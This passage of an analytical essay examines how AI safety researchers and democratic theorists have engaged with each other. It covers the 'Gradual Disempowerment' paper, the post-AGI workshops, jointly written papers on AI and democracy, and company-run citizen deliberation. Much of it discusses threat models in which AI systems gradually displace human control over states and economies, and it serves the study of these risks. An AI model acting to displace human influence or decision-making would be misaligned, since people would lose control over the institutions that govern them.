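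Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, crime falls, public services improve and people still vote, but the important decisions no longer depend on what they want. Many people might not notice this because their incomes could be rising. In the absolute case, people lose basic freedoms or cannot afford food and energy because machines outbid them for land and resources.

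Their main evidence is the rentier state, which lives off oil or other resources and needs little tax from its citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, draws on this comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It wrongly claims that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on health care and public-sector jobs for their citizens. But those citizens cannot remove their rulers, so the two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

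Norway is a harder case for the theory. It earns a great deal from oil and is still among the most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy long before it found the oil. Citizens' usefulness to the state may therefore matter more for winning democracy than for keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that oil replaced Norwegians' taxes but the state still needs them to run its hospitals, courts and army, and AI might replace that work as well.

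*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this paper and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A financial crash or a popular revolt could break that pattern, although AI has advanced very quickly since the two accounts appeared.

A democratic theorist might also object that Kulveit and colleagues call a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, leaving aside whether it is just. On that definition, it is difficult to say what is wrong with relative disempowerment if people are satisfied with their services and do not miss having a say. A theory of legitimacy could explain the problem, because such a government would rule people who had no real control over it, however content they were.

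The paper passes the second test more clearly than anything from Stanford. Without Tilly and the rentier states, its section on government would have little evidence. But the safety researchers got these ideas from books and articles, and published the paper before holding their first workshop.

### Who spoke at the post-AGI workshops

Four of the paper's authors, David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, organised the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop on 14 July 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto supported the workshop. Their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists political theory first among the fields the workshop would draw on.

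The questions in the announcement were more abstract than most political theorists would have chosen. The organisers asked whether aligning each AI with one person would solve global coordination problems, and whether fierce competition would make it hard to preserve values that bring no competitive advantage. They also asked which good arrangements for humanity, if any, would be stable. A theorist of legitimacy would have wanted to discuss what makes an arrangement good and who decides before asking whether it would be stable.

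The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists thirteen speakers. Morgan MacInnes of the University of Toronto was a political scientist, but none of the speakers was a political theorist. Aviv Ovadya spoke about how democratic institutions could adapt to AI, for example by using AI delegates. Kirthana Singh Khurana, from a law faculty, compared aligning AI with making companies serve the public. Most of the others came from AI research or from non-profits concerned with AI's effects.

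MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how competition can push states to treat their own citizens worse. Schaeffer (2025) summarises the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*: a society's institutions affect both its people's well-being and its ability to compete. Over time, competition selects the institutions that compete best, whether or not people live well under them. A technology that looks harmless can therefore make life worse if it gives an advantage to states that spend less on their citizens' welfare.

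Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied to MacInnes, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones are copied, to argue that competition does not always have this result. If only two states compete, for example, they can reach an equilibrium that protects their citizens' welfare. That is more reassuring if the United States and China remain the only serious competitors in AI than if dozens of states join them.

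This was the clearest direct exchange at any of these workshops, because a political scientist made a claim about states and a researcher from an AI governance institute answered it with a model whose assumptions anyone could check. But Schaeffer, a machine learning researcher in the audience, could not tell whether MacInnes's talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". Machine learning researchers may have expected a prediction they could test, and MacInnes had only 13 minutes to connect a general theory to historical cases.

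Richard Ngo's talk needed a political theorist even more. He expected future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and suggested they might have healthy but unequal relationships, like those between parents and children. According to Schaeffer's notes on the discussion, Ngo said an earlier version of his idea had been a kind of aristocracy, and he was now trying to combine it with modern egalitarian views. In the seventeenth century John Locke attacked the theory that kings rule as fathers do, partly because children grow up and stop owing their parents obedience. People who fell far behind AI might never grow up in that sense, so Ngo would have to explain what would end or at least limit the stronger side's authority.

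For the second workshop, in San Diego on 3 December 2025, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked participants to assume that AI would eventually transform the world and that people would be able to control or align it. Lazar and Pascal had made almost the same assumptions in the last part of their essay on AGI and democracy. These assumptions exclude most of what safety researchers usually argue about and leave questions about work, culture and government.

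The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* nevertheless lists only one political philosopher among its nine speakers, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, who was due to speak on how to resist disempowerment. Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, was due to argue for taking human power after AGI seriously. Her earlier account of existential risk describes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken a society until it can no longer recover, so its main concern is resilience. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead about institutions that work very well without people. The other speakers included the economist Anton Korinek, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic and Deger Turan, one of Kulveit's five co-authors.

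The third workshop, planned for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley, was closer to politics than the first two. One of its three themes was how political systems could adapt "to a world where humans are no longer necessary". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* gave an early list of ten speakers, including the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch. Samuel Hammond was to talk about statecraft and Anton Leicht about countries that AGI might leave permanently on the periphery, but nobody on the list is known mainly as a democratic theorist.

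The three line-ups had 32 speaking slots, of which a political scientist filled one and a political philosopher another. The organisers listed political theory first among their original fields, so they clearly saw its relevance. The workshops took place beside machine learning conferences in 2025 and at a venue popular with safety researchers in 2026, and few political theorists would already have been in any of those places.

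### What the organisers concluded

After the first workshop, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that no one had yet proposed an "especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". The best plan he knew of was still to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. He wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He also worried that the workshop would falsely reassure outsiders that experts had the problem under control.

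Duvenaud came away thinking that historical parallels were useful because they make an abstract future easier to discuss. MacInnes had offered several, so this may be a case of a safety researcher learning from a political scientist. But Duvenaud did not credit MacInnes or say that he had changed his mind, which means the remark does not pass the first test.

One of the organisers was slightly more hopeful after the December workshop. Nobody had a good account of how the world could be pleasant for people after AGI, but participants had begun to agree on some useful ways to approach the question, and had learned that a basic income for everyone in the world would be enormously expensive. Some participants thought alignment was easy and wanted to get on with the remaining problems. Others thought it was hard and hoped those problems would persuade people to stop building AGI. The organiser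 found the tension between the two groups productive.

Another participant was disappointed that there had been so little specific discussion of economics and politics, and thought this was mainly because it was nobody's job to think about such questions. Comparative political scientists do study how governments treat people they do not need, in oil states, in colonies and under military rule, but they do not usually ask what would happen if no government needed its people.

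The workshops partly meet the third test, since they turned a paper into a recurring programme. Follow-up research has mostly gone in other directions. Several posts listed under Duvenaud's name on LessWrong concern how AI systems understand their own identity. Another is a study of real conversations with AI assistants, which looks for patterns that could leave the user disempowered. It applies the idea of disempowerment to individuals who rely on AI for advice, which is easier to measure than a state's dependence on its citizens.

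Duvenaud has also pointed to plans for an index of gradual disempowerment, which would track how much control people are losing. It would need contributions from both fields. Researchers would have to measure whether voters' wishes still affected what governments did, because people would go on voting, and turnout and the number of elections would not reveal the loss that his paper describes. Political scientists have tried to measure this influence for decades and still argue about it.

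### Democracy builders in Seoul

The Seoul workshop took place on 5 July 2026, again alongside ICML, and had a more practical purpose than the post-AGI meetings. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on new technologies, hosted it with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among people and AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023, sponsored it.

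According to Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation*, the workshop was held because the many people building AI tools for public deliberation had little contact with those who run democratic institutions or study the long-term governance of AI. The organisers therefore chose three themes: tools for deliberation, the concentration of power as AI advances, and what works in existing democracies. They invited about fifty people for a day of talks and working sessions.

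The institute lists fifty participants. Most are AI researchers or people who build tools for deliberation, and a few run democratic projects. None is listed with a politics or philosophy department, though one is a researcher from ISEAS, a Singapore institute that studies Southeast Asian politics and society. Safety researchers who work on power were better represented. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, says that far too few people study the subject and names three organisations that do. Two of those organisations, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, had a total of three people in Seoul.

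According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Supercooperation’*, much of the discussion was about tools already in use. Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025, has an AI chatbot that helps citizens turn their complaints into draft policies. Citizens must confirm that the chatbot's summary matches their experience before the party receives it. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026 with almost 7% of the vote. Participants generally agreed that AI works best in narrow roles like the chatbot's, where it helps people make decisions but does not make them itself.

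Participants were less confident about conflict, noting that AI becomes less useful when people want opposite things. Team Mirai takes no position on divisive issues and does not act on them without consensus. A theorist in Schumpeter's tradition would say that politics begins with such disagreements. Someone has to decide whether to raise a tax even if half the country objects, and a party that waits for consensus leaves that decision to others.

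The participants ended the day with a poll on Pol.is, a website where people vote on short statements. Fifty-seven people cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements, an average of about 20 each. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, participants agreed most widely with a prediction that most of today's AI tools for cooperation would not survive real political incentives. This result is more convincing because many of the voters build such tools, and people rarely predict that their own work will fail. However, each voter could have been thinking of other people's tools.

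The statement that participants rejected most was a prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents, because people do not know what they want. This result is harder to interpret. Some voters may have thought that AI would still be too unreliable by then. Others may have objected to the idea that people do not know what they want, or believed that people should govern themselves even if an AI would do it better. Separate statements on these points would have shown how many of these technologists held the last view, which is closest to democratic theory.

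Foresight had designed the day to produce concrete collaborations, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's account, published in August, does not name any new paper, grant or project that came out of it. The account does mention that Change.org hired the two makers of Habermolt, a system in which AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Both were already speaking as Change.org staff at the workshop, so the workshop cannot have led to their jobs. In their closing remarks, Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute and Lewis Hammond said that small groups were already working on these questions, and invited anyone who needed contacts or money to get in touch. A grant that followed from this invitation would count under the third test.

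The organisers also confronted the builders with the gradual disempowerment argument in a public conversation with Duvenaud. A representative of the Cooperative AI Foundation told him that "every Malthusian prediction in history has been wrong" and asked why this time was different. The economist Thomas Malthus expected population growth to outrun the food supply, but synthetic fertiliser later allowed farmers to feed far more people. Perhaps some invention or reform nobody has thought of yet will preserve human influence in the same way.

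The paper that Duvenaud co-wrote answers that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to work the machines could not do, but AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs that replace old ones. Malthus was also more accurate about the centuries before he wrote than the question implied, because for most of history better harvests led mainly to larger populations, not richer ones. That changed when economies needed skilled people and invested in them, and Duvenaud expects AI to remove this need.

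He was not completely resigned, and put the odds that things would go well at about one in five. He thought the task was to align civilisation, not just one model. His paper calls a society aligned when it gives people what they want, and an AI that studied everyone closely might do that better than any parliament. Attendees voted the same day against letting AI agents decide on those grounds.

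## Papers written jointly

Safety researchers and people who work on democracy have coauthored at least three papers since 2024: a research agenda with 14 authors, a review of AI's effects on democracy with 23, and a draft on political risks with 28. Unlike workshop participants, coauthors have to agree on a text. They can do this by settling a disagreement, presenting both sides of it or leaving it out.

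### The 2024 research agenda

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) grew mostly out of conversations at a 2023 workshop held by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley. Its authors also thank participants in discussions at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That institute co-organised the November 2023 workshop on sociotechnical safety, so the agenda may be one of the few papers to which the November workshop contributed.

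The authors include the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, and Aviv Ovadya, who designs democratic processes. None is known mainly as a democratic theorist, though the political philosopher Seth Lazar commented on an earlier version.

Curtis and colleagues chose their proposals in a way that left out a good deal of politics. They dropped ideas that had little support, that nobody was available to discuss in depth, or that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or restructuring companies. The last rule is reasonable for a research agenda, but scholars do study whether an AI company should answer to its investors or to the public, and that question is central to the dispute over AI power.

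Fifteen proposals remained: seven on governing AI, five on understanding AI systems and three on their social effects. Several widen the purpose of ordinary safety research. For example, one is to judge an explanation of a model's behaviour partly by whether it helps people predict and correct the model. Another is to investigate AI accidents as others studied the *Challenger* explosion, looking at decisions and institutional culture as well as faulty parts.

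The proposals on government are closer to democratic theory. Curtis and colleagues concede that no formula for combining people's preferences can settle who has a say, how to measure what they want or how to add it up. They want experiments on which kinds of public deliberation work best, but insist that deliberation must have "real power and control" over decisions about AI, because otherwise companies could use it for "democracy washing". They also propose research on something like a constitution for AI systems that operate across borders, in which some bodies might hold a veto.

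Another proposal is to design the AI as a set of three tools. One would help people write a specification of what a good solution must do, a second would suggest solutions, and a third would prove that a solution meets the specification. If a city used such a system to redesign its bus routes, residents could check the limit on walking distances before the software drew any routes. This would bring disagreements into the open, but the software could not choose between the different specifications that drivers, pensioners and taxpayers might want.

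Curtis and colleagues discuss reward models, which learn from people's judgements and then score an AI's answers during training. They argue that if such a model counts preferences about what *other* people do, the combined preferences may restrict those people's freedom. Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to utilitarianism in the 1970s, arguing that preferences about how other people live should not count. Curtis and colleagues don't mention that debate, which a political philosopher among them would probably have recognised.

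There is little evidence that anyone took up a proposal because of the agenda. Some of the proposed work was already under way at the authors' own organisations. A University of Southern California centre, for instance, was surveying Americans about AI and found that the share who had used a large language model rose from roughly 10% in spring 2023 to 18% that autumn. California has since passed a law protecting whistleblowers at large AI developers, as the agenda recommended, but nothing connects the law to the agenda.

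Samuel Curtis and colleagues, including Luke Thorburn, Krueger and Deger Turan, posted the agenda on SSRN, a repository for research papers, in March 2025. Shallow Review's *Aligned to who?* lists it among the outputs of an area of safety research with an estimated 5 to 15 full-time staff, and names Lazar and Thorburn among the people in that area. Curtis is listed at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where parts of the agenda could be put into practice. Krueger and Turan later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", which deals directly with the power of states and companies.

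### A review by 23 authors

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) involved more political expertise. Christopher Summerfield is a psychologist at Oxford, and his co-authors include Hélène Landemore, a democratic theorist at Yale, and Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard. Two co-authors worked at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Four more, including Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, signed as independent contributors. The authors state that their opinions are personal and may not match their organisations' policies. Few of them are known for research on loss of control, so the review brought democratic theorists together with company researchers more than with core AI safety researchers.

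Summerfield and colleagues begin with the dispute over what democracy is. Alongside the competitive and deliberative accounts, they include a third that emphasises pressure from organised interests. They point out that language is essential to all three, so machines that can converse will affect democracy on any definition. This neatly avoided the need for 23 people to agree on one, but it also directed the review towards what citizens read and hear, and away from who owns the machines.

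The review divides AI's effects on democracy into epistemic, material and foundational ones.

Epistemic effects concern citizens' ability to make informed choices. The main claim is that AI could spread falsehoods and manipulate voters, but could also inform them and help them find common ground. The evidence on persuasion was less alarming than many people expected. Messages written by GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2–4%. GPT-4 was more persuasive than political consultants in one study, but Claude 3 Opus was no more persuasive than ordinary people in another. None of the three studies that measured whether tailoring messages to individuals helped found a significant advantage. Conversation seemed more powerful, since three rounds reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, an effect that could last two months.

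Some of the hopeful evidence was also weak. ChatGPT agreed with human fact-checkers on about 70% of more than 20,000 news items, but it did equally well on events after its training data ended, so it must have been judging what sounded plausible. In another study, people were just as likely to believe and share items that ChatGPT had marked false as those it had marked true. All these results come from models that are now very old, so they provide little evidence about current systems.

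Material effects are those on the machinery of democracy, such as voter rolls, elections and public administration. Summerfield and colleagues claim that AI could overload this machinery or help people misuse it, but could also make it work better. One study found that models gave inaccurate answers to more than half of practical questions about voting in the United States. Activists were using a tool called EagleAI to challenge voters' registrations in bulk on weak evidence, and at least one county in Georgia had approved it for maintaining its rolls. On the positive side, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil had passed a law written entirely by a language model, and the UK government had launched a chatbot to answer questions about its services.

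Foundational effects concern the principles underlying democracy, such as equality and the accountability of people in power. Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI could weaken these principles by centralising government, increasing inequality and letting officials blame a machine for their decisions. An airline had already argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes. But AI could also strengthen democracy by creating wealth, improving services and giving citizens a larger role in policy. This part has the least evidence, because experimenters can measure in an afternoon how a message changes someone's opinion, but they can't use the same method to test whether a country is losing its commitment to equality.

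Summerfield and colleagues discuss AI companies' own power only briefly. They warn that the wealth from AI could gather in a few multinational companies, and that governments may fall so far behind that "corporations instead of democratic polities" make the critical choices. They conclude this could reinforce a *perception* that democracy serves elites. A democratic theorist might reply that if companies really made those choices, the perception would be correct and the loss of democratic control would be the main harm. Summerfield and colleagues call for designing AI and democratic institutions to fit together, but they do not recommend breaking up companies, regulating them more strictly or building public alternatives.

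*The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, the published version of the review, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2025 with the same 23 authors. The preprint's abstract reports that others see opportunities for democracy in AI, whereas the published version argues for those opportunities itself. It is also firmer about the dangers, stating that AI "clearly poses substantial challenges". More than a year of further work therefore made the authors more willing to assert both the opportunities and the dangers, but the published abstract still does not mention the companies' power.

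### From 14 authors to 28 in a month

The newest paper comes from a group around Zhijing Jin, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who leads the non-profit EuroSafeAI. In EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Research*, the group describes its aim as AI safety for democracy, with a focus on interactions among many AI systems. Coefficient Giving funded part of the work.

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) had 14 authors on 23 February, and a line on its title page invited more senior ones. By 25 March it had 28 authors and a new title, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. The newcomers included Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading advocate of AI safety; and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister. None of the 28 lists a politics department. According to a note in the draft,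 only the corresponding author necessarily endorses every claim. This must have made it easier to recruit prominent people, and it makes their signatures weaker evidence of agreement.

The group was growing between the paper's two versions. The February version set out six ways in which AI could damage institutions and assumed that the systems were well aligned. The March version added a seventh, power concentration, and argued that alignment methods cause some of the damage. It also added citizens' assemblies and a case from Taiwan. Tang is the most likely source of the Taiwanese material, but the draft does not credit any particular change to anyone.

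### Government as a loop

The paper defines the danger as a loss of collective self-determination, which is a society's ability to form shared judgements and act on them through accountable institutions. To locate the damage, it uses a 1960s model by the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch that describes government as a system that processes information.

At the input stage, citizens vote, protest, file appeals or comment on proposed rules. At the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies turn these demands into decisions. At the feedback stage, these institutions announce and explain their decisions so that people can object and adjust their next demands. Each stage may seem to work even when the connections between them fail. For example, an agency could publish prompt, well-written decisions that no longer depend on anything citizens told it.

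Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify seven failure modes and say how each relates to alignment:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate has fewer ways of describing a problem | Alignment methods help to cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember their users and try to please them make beliefs harder to revise | Alignment methods help to cause it |
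| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more plausible submissions than they can read | It persists under good alignment |
| Epistemic flood | People can produce political content far more cheaply than others can check it | It persists under good alignment |
| Unauditable authority | Citizens and regulators cannot reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Better alignment would help with part of it |
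| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models that carry their developers' norms | Alignment methods help to cause it |
| Power concentration | Governments depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | It persists under good alignment |

The two failures of belief can happen together, although they look contradictory. Two neighbours who disagree about immigration might both use AI to write letters to a newspaper, and the letters might frame the issue in the same way. In private, each neighbour's assistant could still keep confirming what its user already thought. The authors cite an experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal details about its opponents, raised the odds of agreement by more than 80% compared with human debaters. Because of that comparison, the figure does not isolate the effect of the personal details, so it does not necessarily contradict the earlier review's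 finding on tailored messages.

Congestion is the clearest case of a danger that alignment cannot remove. Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments on a new rule, and 1,000 people send one each. Someone who uses AI to send ten different comments has a better chance of being heard, so others do the same. If everyone does it, the agency receives 10,000 comments but can still read only 1,000, so nobody gains. A person who still writes one comment by hand then has a one in ten chance of having it read. Every comment may be honest and polite, and testing the model's individual answers would reveal nothing wrong.

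The argument about auditing is only partly about alignment. A court can cross-examine an official about the reasons for a decision, but nobody can yet confirm that the reasoning a model displays is what produced its answer. Better alignment research might solve that problem, but it would not give a regulator time to review millions of decisions or access to a model that the law protects as a trade secret.

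On power concentration, the paper largely repeats the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment" that rulers listen to people they need. It adds the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between economic, ideological, military and political power. Citizens who lost influence in one of these areas could often use another to win it back, for example by striking against a government that ignored their votes. AI could weaken citizens in all four areas at once.

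### When a government buys a model

Normative centralisation is the failure mode that most requires work from both political theorists and AI safety researchers. Henry Farrell, who later wrote for the Knight series, and the political scientist Abraham Newman had shown how states that control a shared network, such as the SWIFT system for payments between banks, can coerce others by threatening to exclude them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see similar choke points in the supply of chips and cloud computing. A government cut off from either would know it was being coerced.

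A developer writes a model's norms into a document such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and a government that buys the model gets those norms with it. The developer makes no threat, and officials may not notice any influence.

Suppose a labour ministry buys a foreign model to draft advice on disputes between employers and unions. The developer has trained the model to be even-handed on contested political questions. But the country's law requires officials to give extra weight to workers, because they usually have less bargaining power. The model presents both sides as equals, and busy officials send out its drafts with few changes. After several thousand cases, the ministry is following a policy that differs from the one parliament passed and that no minister or voter chose. The developer's tests would show that alignment had succeeded, because the model has done what its constitution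 specifies.

The ministry could fix this by instructing or retraining the model, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that many contracts allow it. The danger is therefore greatest for governments that lack the staff to notice the problem or the authority to correct it. A group of countries could also adapt a model with downloadable weights and run it themselves. But they would still need chips from a few suppliers, and they would lose the support that commercial providers offer and have to agree on whose values to use. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would let representative groups of citizens in each country help write the norms.

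They also cite President Trump's February 2026 order that the US government stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over how it could use them. They say that decisions about norms were being made outside established democratic processes, but they avoid the hardest question, which is whether the company or the government was right. Lazar and Cuéllar had warned that perfectly obedient AI could help a president end a democracy, and a developer's norms might make a model refuse. The same norms could also obstruct a lawful policy that most voters support. A democratic theorist would want to know who may overrule the developer, and on what grounds, before calling its influence a failure.

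### Recommendations and replies to critics

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make seven recommendations:

1. Simulate how institutions cope with large amounts of AI-generated participation.
2. Train models to express uncertainty and disagree with users when they should.
3. Limit how independently AI acts in government.
4. Set safeguards in advance that take effect when public bodies use more capable AI.
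5. Keep records of AI-assisted decisions and verify that participants are real people.
6. Buy from several providers and make it easy to switch between them.
7. Fund citizens' assemblies and require regulators to adopt their advice or explain why not.

The fourth paper borrows from AI companies, which have promised stronger precautions when their models reach certain levels of capability. Under its proposal, a court that used AI only for internal research would have few extra duties. If the court began using AI to recommend bail, it would have to tell defendants, keep full records, have a person approve each decision and allow appeals. The public would help set the thresholds. This idea could hardly exist without the safety field's work on capability thresholds, so it passes the second test, which is whether one group's argument relies on a concept from the other.

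The main evidence for the last recommendation is a Taiwanese assembly of 447 randomly selected citizens on fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes of public figures. Parliament passed a law along the lines they proposed, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. This drop supports the law more than the assembly, because officials might have written similar rules without the assembly.

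The authors answer two objections. One, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that societies adapt to new technology without central direction, as they did to the printing press. In February they replied that AI leaves too little time. In March they added that concentrated wealth can also weaken the political organisations through which societies adapt. The March reply is better because it would hold even if AI progress slowed.

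The other objection is that good enough alignment would prevent the problems. The paper rejects this view and cites a 2019 book by Russell, among other works, as holding it. Russell later joined the paper, and the citation stayed in. If the book does hold that view, his signature might mean that he changed his mind, which the first test looks for. But he has not said that the draft changed his views, and its note on endorsement means that he need not agree with this passage. The citation may also simplify what he wrote.

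### Where the authors reached agreement

All three groups of authors avoided the dispute between safety and ethics researchers by choosing problems that matter whether or not catastrophe is near. The 28 authors also explained why such problems matter in both cases. A flood of public comments is already a problem for a small agency, and if it stops government from working, nobody will be able to regulate more dangerous systems later. They also agreed, at least on paper, that safety researchers could succeed at alignment and still leave democracy worse off.

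Theorists still disagree about what democracy is. Summerfield and colleagues list the main theories. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rely mostly on Habermas and Landemore, who emphasise discussion, and do not respond to theorists in Schumpeter's tradition, who would put electoral competition first.

The largest omission is ownership. Curtis and colleagues excluded changes to corporate structure, and Summerfield and colleagues wrote a few sentences about company power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe that power at length, yet none of their seven recommendations would tax AI companies, break them up or create a public competitor. Having several suppliers would keep a government from depending on one of them, but it would do little for citizens whose work neither the government nor the companies needed any more. None of the three groups discusses whether democracies should permit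 AGI at all, the question Lazar and Pascal put first. People who work for AI companies, or who disagree about halting development, might have refused to sign a paper that answered it.

The March 2026 draft uses the most political theory but has the fewest political theorists among its authors. It repeatedly cites Landemore, who is not an author, for its claim that democracies make better decisions when people bring different perspectives. Its section on power concentration relies on Tilly and the research on oil states, as "Gradual Disempowerment" did, and here too the ideas seem to have come from reading rather than collaboration. Landemore did co-write the review, but it would need few changes if her theory were removed.

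Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the review as a survey of the field and present their own work as a more detailed account of particular mechanisms. They do not cite the 2024 agenda. The earlier form of their argument appears in *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, which the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists among its papers. Its abstract keeps the February emphasis on widespread use and mentions neither harm caused by alignment methods nor citizens' assemblies.

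## AI-assisted citizen deliberation and the dispute over what democracy is

The 28-author paper recommends citizens' assemblies, and AI companies have also shown interest in them. From 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran or paid for experiments in which ordinary people helped write rules for an AI system or used one to find common ground. Political parties, trade unions and campaign groups had little part in this work. Critics think the companies and their advisers adopted a narrow idea of democracy that leaves out the struggle for power.

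### Why random selection suited AI companies

Hélène Landemore, the Yale theorist who co-wrote the 2024 review, made the best-known recent case for mini-publics in her book *Open Democracy* (2020). People with money, confidence and connections are more likely to stand for election and win, so politicians resemble one another more than they resemble voters. Landemore thinks this makes them worse at solving problems, because people who know different things and think in different ways can catch mistakes that similar people would all make. Members of a mini-public are chosen by lottery, which produces a varied group and gives every citizen the same chance of being picked. They hear from experts, argue in small groups and make recommendations or decisions.

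However, few people ever get to serve in an assembly. A country with 50 million adults would have to hold more than 333,000 assemblies of 150 people to give each adult one place, and it would soon run out of facilitators. Landemore has therefore suggested that AI could run the discussions, so that a large share of the population could take part.

*Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya 2023) applies similar ideas to the governance of AI itself. Aviv Ovadya describes four changes that he thinks are already under way. Governments are using representative deliberations, AI is making them cheaper and larger, specialist organisations can run them for any client, and technology platforms can use them for their own decisions. He hopes these methods will make democratic decisions possible across borders, where no parliament has authority.

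Citizen deliberation suits AI companies, which have users in many countries but no electorate. They can choose the question, recruit a sample of people within weeks and hire someone to run the discussion.

Henry Farrell, the political scientist who co-wrote two of the Knight essays, suggests a further reason in the newsletter post *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. He draws on Hanna Pitkin's account of the idea that an assembly should resemble the nation as a map resembles the land. Engineers often make simplified copies of complicated things, so making a small copy of the public looks to them like a problem they know how to solve. But such a copy only provides information about the public. Nobody has authorised the members of a mini-public to act for anyone else, and they answer to nobody afterwards, so a company can ignore them when their conclusions are inconvenient. Farrell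 calls his explanation speculative and stresses that many people in the field sincerely want to improve democracy.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding what rules AI should follow. The call defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision transparently. This definition came directly from deliberative theory, and the call would have had little content without it, so it passes the second test. OpenAI thanked both Landemore and Ovadya.

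The suggested questions concerned how models should behave, such as when an assistant may give medical advice or whom it should draw when asked for a picture of a chief executive. OpenAI said it set this limit because researchers could compare a model that followed a proposed rule with one that did not. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also address AI's economic effects and the distribution of its benefits, but the grants did not cover those subjects, and their results did not bind the company.

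OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on subjects including vaccine information, and each guideline had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. In every session, though, a few people strongly believed it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and a majority vote overrode them.

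Several teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, which is a problem for anyone hoping to consult the public once and then train a model. People recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most teams had great difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler found that speech recognition software worked poorly in the languages participants spoke.

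OpenAI responded by creating a Collective Alignment team to gather public input and build it into its models. The team is evidence under the third test, which covers new posts and programmes. It continued this work into 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's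 views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and they were less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. The preferences of members of the public led the company to change a document that guides its models, which is the kind of evidence the fourth test requires. But the participants did not deliberate with one another, make the decision or approve the final wording, so the process was not democratic by the definition OpenAI had published two years earlier.

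OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as something the company is investing in. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI could not have used the 2025 study to choose those five, because people in the study ranked answers to particular prompts and never weighed one value against another.

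### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

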